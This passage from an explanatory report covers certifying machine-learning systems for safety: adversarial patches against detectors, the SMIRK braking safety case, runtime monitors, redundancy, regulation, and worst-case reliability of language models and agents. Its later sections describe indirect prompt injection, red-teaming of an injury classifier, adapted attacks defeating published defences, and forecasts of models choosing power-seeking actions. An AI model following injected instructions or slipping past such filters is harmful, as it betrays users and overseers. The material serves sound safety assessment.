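| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 53.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
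| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

On familiar images, InternVL3 almost always failed by returning no box. On Waymo images, its total failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but most of the failures were boxes in the wrong place. The two GDINO detectors changed similarly. The detectors with fixed classes still failed mainly by returning no box.

Output format explains part of the pattern. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin each answer with a special marker that opens a box, and the patch can suppress that marker. Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5-VL write coordinates as ordinary text and always produce some box, so the patch can only move it. It is unclear why the failures changed so much on Waymo images.

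Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones because a misplaced box looks like a correct detection, while a missing box reveals the failure. This holds for a robot told to find a particular person, but it is much less convincing for a car, since "no box" is also the correct output for an empty road. A lidar sensor could also contradict a box drawn around empty space. The result does show that a monitor designed around the failures seen in development may have to handle different ones in use.

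The tests are limited because Liang and colleagues inserted the patches digitally instead of printing them, and assumed an attacker with full access to the model. The ranking is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. MiniCPM-V, the most robust model with its original prompt, failed on 9.2% of familiar images, but on 42.7% when they reworded the request and kept the same patch. Attacks can also lose their effect as models change. One of the image sets showed people in shirts with patches designed against older detectors, and those patches did not affect the new models.

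### The dispute over small perturbations

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and four colleagues looked for attackers who would need to make changes to an input too small to see, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway because wind can blow them over. As long as a model makes ordinary mistakes, an attacker can also find an input it already gets wrong and use it unaltered. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes that attack easier. Some engineers go further and argue that natural distribution shift causes the harm, so work on small perturbations is largely irrelevant.

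The record of deployed systems mostly supports them. None of the official investigations above attributes the failure to an attacker or a small change to an input. In one of the few known campaigns against driverless cars, in July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis without using an algorithm, by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

The argument is weaker in medicine. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that payments often depend on a diagnosis, which gives some people who submit images a reason to alter them. They control the digital file, and the altered image has to look normal to a doctor, so a tiny change would suit them. But a fraudster could also submit another patient's scan, which no pixel-level defence would detect.

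Defenders of the research reply that small perturbations measure how close the nearest error is, whether or not anyone would exploit it. Liang and colleagues' results show that this distance is only one thing worth measuring. InternVL3 failed to locate the person in 72% of Waymo images with no patch at all, so for that model the ordinary shift did more damage than the attack. Qwen3-VL failed on only 10% without a patch, but its patch then caused failures on 40% of the images that counted. Testing only on unpatched images would have revealed InternVL3's weakness but not Qwen3-VL's vulnerability to the patch. Taori and colleagues also found almost no correlation between resistance to small changes and performance on new photographs, and testing for that resistance would not have alerted a hospital to the problems with the X-ray models.

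The other reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that any defence must first resist small perturbations. This is a sound requirement for claims that a model is robust by itself, and so many defences have been broken that such claims often need checking. The requirement is too strong for whole systems, because a car that keeps a record of signs, or compares camera and lidar data, can resist stickers even if its image classifier would fail at a perturbation of 8/255.

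The most useful method to take from this research is deliberate search, applied to changes the system will actually meet. Before the August 2025 release, Waymo's engineers could have varied the position of a simulated school bus, the timing of its lights and the traffic behind it, and searched for any case in which the car moved while the stop arm was out. The correct behaviour is easy to define, so a computer could have checked every run. The search would have had to include wrong answers from the human assistant to find the January 2026 failure as well.

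## Safety cases, runtime monitors and regulatory requirements

Engineers often build safe systems from parts that sometimes fail, because other parts can catch the failures. A vehicle with an unreliable learned component may be safe for the same reason. Its developer then has to show, in an argument called a safety case, which errors the rest of the system catches, how often and in what conditions.

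### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents one of the few complete safety cases for a learned component. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. The car brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian, a runtime monitor then finds that the object resembles the training data, and the detection passes a few simple rules that reject physically impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.

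The case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages and requires 34 documents and other items of evidence. At each stage, the developer states a claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

The top claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. Borg and colleagues limited that domain to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

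The system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that an attentive driver can usually correct by braking, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Main evidence for SMIRK |
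|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's requirements follow from the system's hazards | Hazard analysis workshop |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture those needs | Formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios, 100 with other objects, automated checks |
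| 4. Learning | The model meets the requirements in internal tests | 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them in independent tests | 208,884 images, tested by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements hold in the whole system and continue to hold in use | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with random variations, and a log of known errors |

Robustness tests are used mainly at stage 5. SMIRK is required to recognise pedestrians whatever their pose, size and appearance, so the testers reported separate results for pedestrians who were near, distant, walking, running or partly hidden, and for men, women and children. Certificates could also support this stage, but Borg and colleagues considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Field data would support the stage 6 claim that the system still meets its requirements in use, but SMIRK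 has none because its developers forbid its use in real vehicles.

These are the results of the independent tests:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
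| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

In the simulated scenarios, SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity for all 25 pedestrians and avoided 23 collisions. In the two collisions that occurred, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK did not brake for any of the other objects. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

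### Where the argument is weakest

The detector alone exceeds the limit for false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23. But within 50 metres, it increased missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927, about nine additional misses for every false detection it removed.

The miss rate averaged 3.2% but varied widely between pedestrians. The independent test set contains only three: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker and 13 were images of the woman. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The pedestrians in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The paper checks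 the limits separately for children, who were hardest for the detector to recognise, but not for the construction worker.

SMIRK also ignores an object permanently once the monitor has rejected it. If the monitor rejects the first image of a construction worker, the car will never brake for him. The simulated scenarios included him only eight times, counting the random variations. With a 9% chance of rejection each time, SMIRK would still pass all eight about 47% of the time.

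The limit for five-image sequences is uncertain too. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK has more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit, so an assessor would have to find out which was intended.

The tests are also less varied than the number of images suggests. More than 200,000 images of three people and two geometric shapes provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to a different person or a deer. Even if the 50 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, braking correctly in all of them would be compatible with a 6% failure rate. Borg and colleagues instead chose the scenarios to cover combinations of conditions.

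The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. Liang and colleagues' patches hid people from a later YOLO detector in 73% of familiar images, and SMIRK's monitor would not help against such a patch. The car does not brake if the patch hides the wearer from the detector, and even if the detector finds the wearer, the monitor may reject the detection because the patch looks unusual, which also prevents braking.

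SMIRK's response to unfamiliar objects is defensible only because an attentive driver can still brake, so a driverless car would need a different response. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends slowing down when the vision system cannot identify an object ahead, and leaving a wide margin around unfamiliar objects that might move.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

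SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then approximately reconstructs the image from them. It usually reconstructs familiar objects better than unfamiliar ones, so the monitor rejects an object if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Borg and colleagues found that the monitor could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

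Given the whole camera image, the autoencoder showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object changed the total reconstruction error too little to stand out. Borg and colleagues therefore gave it only the area around the detected object. A car that must detect both fog and unfamiliar objects would probably need two monitors.

The National Academies similarly distinguish operational-domain detectors, which check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, from novelty detectors, which look for unfamiliar things within those conditions. A car designed for motorways in good weather could use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog, but if the fog detector is a learned vision model, it will make mistakes too.

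A more basic limit of novelty detection is that a network learns to represent only what it needs for its training task. If it can tell children from cars by size and shape alone, it may not represent wheels, and could treat a child-sized delivery robot as a child. Training on more varied images helps, but the National Academies point out that nobody can guarantee that the images vary in every way that matters. Engineers can test a novelty detector on kinds of objects they kept out of training, but the measured error rate applies to future objects only if the test objects are representative of them, which no one can check before deployment.

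Benchmark results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test images are. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compares many detectors on the same ImageNet network. The best of these had an AUC of about 0.96 for telling familiar images from very different ones, such as textures, but only about 0.78 for telling them from new object classes that resemble the familiar ones. Some detectors rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than the kind they were trained on. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that image generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

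Researchers also sometimes measure error rates at a threshold that would be useless in a vehicle. They often set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. ODIN, a well-known method from 2017, cut that share from 34.7% to 4.3% in one CIFAR-10 test. But at ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means 1,800 false alarms an hour. A car could require several alarms in a row before reacting, but this would delay its response to a real danger.

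Attackers can deceive detectors as well as classifiers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten of the published adversarial-example detectors they attacked. Vikash Sehwag and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes can make leading out-of-distribution detectors accept unfamiliar images. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues responded in 2020 with a detector that can certify, for a particular unfamiliar image, that small changes will not make the classifier confident about it.

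An assessor should ask for a runtime monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate in each relevant condition, and for its results under attacks that target the monitor and the classifier together. The SMIRK results show why the assessor also needs to know how many correct answers the monitor rejects.

### A simple backup controller

A monitor is useful only if the system can respond safely when the monitor raises an alarm. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller operates the system in normal conditions, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A switch transfers control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

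Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. If its speed is v, the delay before braking is t and the brakes slow it at a rate a, it needs a stopping distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, d is about 43 metres. If the switch checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. The switch must therefore trigger the emergency brake at a gap of at least 45 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors and any acceleration by the learned planner.

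The braking rule and the switch are simple enough for conventional verification. Once these are verified, no mistake by the planner can cause a collision with the obstacle, provided the brakes work and the measured gap is correct. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group, recommends this general kind of runtime assurance for machine learning in aircraft.

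The measured gap is the weak point, because the switch never acts if the measurement comes from a camera network that has missed the obstacle. Radar or lidar can measure distance without classifying the object, which reduces dependence on learned vision. But the car still has to determine whether a radar return comes from a pedestrian or a metal plate in the road, or it will brake for harmless objects.

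The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping is often safe for a car on a quiet street, although the robotaxis that stopped during the San Francisco power failure blocked traffic. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying and land it, which is much harder to verify.

### Redundant models and correlated errors

Another common measure is to use two detectors and brake if either one sees a pedestrian. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

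P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each detector. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, and even a small ρ makes a big difference:

| Correlation ρ | Both detectors miss | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 51 times |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times |

Shared difficult conditions are enough to cause such a correlation. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall, but 40% of the 2% who appear against a low sun. Each then misses about 0.2% of the other pedestrians. Even if the two detectors err independently within each condition, both miss about 0.32% of all pedestrians, nearly all of them in low sun. This is 32 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

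The problem predates machine learning. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people found the same parts of the task hard.

Attacks can make the correlation much stronger. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another, even one with a different design or different training images. Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features offers an explanation. Networks trained for the same task tend to learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features misleads every network that relies on them. An attacker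 can therefore build a substitute model, find an adversarial example for it and use that example against a system whose details are secret.

Suppose a patch hides its wearer from one detector 90% of the time, and a second detector also misses the wearer in 60% of those cases. Both detectors then miss the wearer 54% of the time, even if ordinary tests found almost no correlation between their misses. An assessor who measures correlation only on ordinary images could underestimate how often both detectors miss on attacked images by a factor of thousands.

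Engineers can lower the correlation by using sensors that work on different principles, such as cameras and radar. Glare can still affect two cameras at once, even if their networks were trained differently. Some conditions also affect different types of sensors, as heavy fog and rain do with cameras and lidar. Testing for independence also takes a lot of data. To support a claim that two detectors jointly miss at most 0.01% of pedestrians, a developer would need about 30,000 independent pedestrians with no joint misses.

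Reliability also depends on how a system combines its detectors. SMIRK brakes only if its radar, detector and monitor all agree, which reduces ghost braking but means that an error in any one of them can cause it to miss a pedestrian. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, a system that requires both to agree misses 1.99%, almost twice as many as one detector alone.

### What standards and regulators require

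None of the main standards, laws and guidance documents sets a numerical threshold for robustness. They mostly list what developers should consider and require them to justify their own limits and tests.

| Document | Status | Robustness threshold | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Published in 2022 | Developer sets it | Process for finding and reducing risks; developer chooses the tests |
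| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Developer sets it | Safety life cycle and assurance argument; developer chooses the tests |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Developer sets it | Safety case with independent assessment; no set test |
| EASA rules for AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025; not final in September 2026 | None | General objectives; applicant proposes how to meet them |
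| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024; not binding | None | None |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, aviation | Draft, with target dates in 2026 | Follows from the aircraft's safety assessment | Development process |
| FDA change-control plans, medical devices | Final guidance since December 2024 | Manufacturer proposes it and FDA reviews it | Manufacturer proposes it and FDA reviews it |
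| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | "Appropriate" level | Names threats and kinds of safeguard, but no test |

For vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a camera cannot see in glare. Borg and colleagues describe a process in which engineers test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under separate cybersecurity standards. An attack such as a sticker on a road sign is therefore easy to overlook if the safety and security teams work separately.

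ISO/PAS 8800 adapts vehicle safety standards to AI, covering the AI system's data, training and monitoring in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600 lists many hazards and pitfalls that a developer's safety case has to address. The National Academies cite it as a good example because it requires developers to support every claim with evidence and reasoning. American law does not require carmakers to follow UL 4600.

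Aviation has the most demanding safety tradition, but its rules for machine learning are the least complete. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews the existing standards and explains why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The main difficulty is that engineers cannot trace a trained network's weights to written requirements the way they can trace lines of code.

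The same committee, which SAE International runs jointly with the European body EUROCAE, is writing the replacement. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE had listed a target of 31 December 2026. Regulators must then accept the standard as a way to meet their rules before a manufacturer can use it to certify a system.

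The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with its AI rules than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments on it closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

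The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. It recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* similarly predicts that manufacturers will start with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly.

The main American innovation in regulating AI medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the retrained model reaches an agreed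 accuracy on images from both the old and new scanners.

This is a sensible answer to distribution shift, but it depends on good tests being agreed. If the plan checks only average accuracy, a retrained model could pass, because of underspecification, even though it performs worse at one hospital than before.

The FDA handles attacks mainly through cybersecurity requirements. In March 2026 it recognised a report on cybersecurity threats to machine-learning devices, according to the medical instrumentation association that wrote the report (AAMI, 2026). Manufacturers can cite a recognised document in their applications, but recognition does not make it compulsory.

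Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of adversarial robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article also suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but the Act leaves the choice of tests to technical standards and developers.

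The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars and aircraft. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors.

The lack of thresholds is partly justified. A limit on pixel changes that made sense for a scanner would be meaningless for a flight controller, and a fixed number would encourage developers to train for one test. But without thresholds, two developers of similar products can set very different limits, as SMIRK's uncertain choice between 1% and 3% illustrates. Regulators could require developers to report a few common measures, such as the miss rate in each part of the operational design domain, without fixing the acceptable value for every product.

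### Whether current methods are good enough to certify

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it can make a model better on common cases and worse on rare ones, and no one can collect training data for every situation. They also describe verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. The VGG-16 proofs in the 2026 verification competition are too narrow to overturn that judgement.

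The report's remedy is to divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, instead of treating it as one distribution. Engineers would set a target for each scenario according to the harm an error could cause, then collect enough data to meet it. A separate team would use its own data to test the system. Each learned component would also have a novelty detector, and engineers would retrain the system when it encountered something new. Setting separate targets should expose failures like SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker.

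This plan still depends on the right list of scenarios. Waymo's school-bus failures arose from a priority rule combined with a new prediction method, and a team could have listed "stopped school bus" as a scenario without testing that combination. The National Academies acknowledge that methods for evaluating whole systems in their real environment barely exist, and list ten research gaps, including tools for specifying data and ways to detect when a model has learned a shortcut.

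People who favour certification with current methods can point out that no safety-critical system is perfect and that delay can cause harm. Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate, so keeping them off the road until someone solves perception would probably have caused more injuries. Regulators can also limit the operational design domain, require a backup and withdraw approval if problems appear. Formal proofs can support applications to certify narrow functions such as aircraft collision avoidance.

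Opponents reply that a safety case can be complete and still be wrong. The SMIRK safety case followed a recognised method, used an independent test team and had its requirements inspected by several organisations, yet its published results appear to breach its own limit. A commercial developer has more reason to overlook such a problem, and outsiders usually cannot see the evidence. The most important assumptions, such as that the test data include the right kinds of novelty, remain untested until the system is in use.

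The case for certification is strong where a verified backup can prevent harm without relying on the learned component, or where a person has enough time and information to correct the component's mistakes. It is much weaker for a driverless vehicle that depends on learned perception to detect danger. A regulator may still be justified in allowing such a vehicle to operate where its record is good, but should limit permission to a stated area and software version, and require new evidence before expanding the area or allowing a new version.

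## Worst-case reliability of language models and AI agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or browsing the web. Ordinary tests miss rare failures in both, as they do in image classifiers, but for language models and agents it is harder to define which inputs a test or proof should cover. They are also used far more, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can still happen every day.

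### What changes when the input is text

The brightness of a pixel can change gradually, so a limit such as 8/255 defines a set of images that look the same to a person. Text changes by whole tokens, and the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. "Give her the drug" and "Do not give her the drug" differ by two words but have opposite meanings. "Administer the medicine to the patient" shares only one word with the first sentence but can mean the same thing. Researchers have no agreed measure of distance in meaning, so they either choose a narrow perturbation set, such as replacing words with listed synonyms, or allow any input and ask people to judge the result.

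Language models also usually generate text partly at random. The same request can produce a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next, so each input has a probability of failure instead of a loss of 0 or 1.

The harm an agent causes can depend on a sequence of actions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor early error can cascade into a serious one. For example, an agent might mistake the backup folder for the temporary folder and delete the backups in a routine clean-up, even if it makes no other errors. Risk also accumulates without such cascades. If each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a task with 1,000 actions has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm.

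An agent's threat model also has to include everything the agent reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose private data through a crafted email without the user clicking anything.

### Redwood's attempt to eliminate one kind of failure

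In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether adversarial training could make a text system almost perfectly reliable in one narrow respect. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts, without introducing any physical injury to a character. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored each proposed sentence and rejected those it rated too likely to contain an injury.

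The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts from fan fiction. Then they attacked it in three rounds, adding the failures to the training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to recognise. In the second, another language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The attacks could use any text, so human labellers had to decide whether each example contained an injury.

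For the final tests, the researchers set a very cautious threshold and rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. Human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. These are the results before and after adversarial training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in 100,033 randomly drawn excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
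| Average time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but they still found one in under an hour. The random test cannot show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from 0.01% to 0.3%, and the first version of the classifier did equally well. Most of the reliability came from the cautious threshold. That threshold was practical because the system could propose another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one, which is not possible in every application.

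The researchers had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They later concluded that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of them used the tool to write a blatantly violent example in about 40 minutes, and the classifier scored it at only 0.10%. They suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style, much as the defended Go programs had learned to counter only particular attacks.

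They left open the possibility that adversarial training could work. Their classifier was small and often failed to understand a scene, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and they updated the model only once during the last round. A modern model would understand the stories much better. But the measurement problem would remain. In a random test of 100,000 excerpts, their best classifier missed two injuries and their worst missed three, a difference too small to tell them apart.

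### Defences for text under attack and under proof

Developers have since proposed many defences against harmful requests and prompt injection. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each defence. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Many earlier defences for image models also failed when re-tested with adapted attacks.

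Certified defences avoid this problem for the changes they cover. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews and proved their robustness to word substitutions drawn from a fixed list for each word. If 50 words in a review have five replacements each, there are 6⁵⁰ versions of the review, or about 10³⁹. To cover all the combinations at once, they represented each word and its replacements as ranges of numbers and used interval bound propagation. When an attack chose the substitutions, their networks kept 75% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinarily trained network. The proof does not cover a reordered sentence or a synonym missing from the list.

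In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which provides a certificate for harmful requests. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on the full request and each shortened version. It refuses if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request without the attacker's addition, so if the filter flags that request as harmful, the system refuses whichever tokens the attacker adds, up to the limit of 20.

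The proof is short and correct, but it guarantees little. It does not cover reworded requests, and it helps only with requests that the filter would have recognised anyway. The filter's recognition rate is an average-case figure from a test set. Checking more versions of a request also creates more opportunities to refuse harmless ones. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly, exceeding 166,000 for a text of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. Neither certificate establishes whether a sequence of an agent's actions is safe.

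### A one-in-a-million failure at 100 million requests a day

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, and people send it 100 million requests a day. It gives about 100 dangerous answers a day, or one every 14 minutes. A test with 10,000 requests of the same kind has a 99% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, three million test requests without a dangerous answer would support the claim that the rate is at most one in a million, which still allows 100 dangerous answers a day. To support the claim that there is less than one a day would take 300 million test requests, or three days' worth of traffic.

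The answers also have to be judged, and an automatic grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for every real failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a small test. A request that produces only safe answers in a test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They call this its elicitation probability, p. They measured p by sampling many answers to the same request or, more cheaply, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful text. Their forecast has three steps:

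1. Measure p for each of a few hundred test requests and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ψ(n) = c + k · ln n, where ψ(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against the threshold is roughly a straight line.

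In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a p of one in 100 million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in a million. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.75:

| Number of requests | Expected p of the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
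| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 100 million | 1 in 27 |

Testers would have seen no harmful answers, but a day's traffic is forecast to include a request that has about a 4% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models of 2024, using up to 100,000 generated requests for information about dangerous substances. They also tested whether instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose actions like seeking power in multiple-choice questions. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. These are the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

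| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful text from the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of job instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some were much worse than others. The method underestimated the risk of the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a more realistic test with sampled answers, 75% of its predictions about whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct. Such forecasts are too rough to demonstrate that a system meets a strict failure-rate limit, but developers can still use them to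 identify a model that is likely to fail in use despite a perfect test record.

The forecasts also assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because attackers adapt and users find new applications. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while the invented example above extends the line by five. The method also depends on risk rising smoothly from one request to the next. If one request in a million always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is the same as before, but a small test gives no sign of it. The method also fails on Gokavarapu and colleagues' counterexample, in which the model's output is flat right up to the edge of the error set.

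### How the success bar changes apparent capability

Many headline results for agents use a very low standard of reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

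METR's estimates for two leading models of late 2025, on the tasks it used then, show how much the choice matters. The last column extends METR's fitted curves to 99% success:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 45 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon at 50% and a slightly shorter one at 80%, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which model is better. The 99% figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far from most of the data, so they only illustrate how quickly the horizon can shrink. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would be difficult because a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

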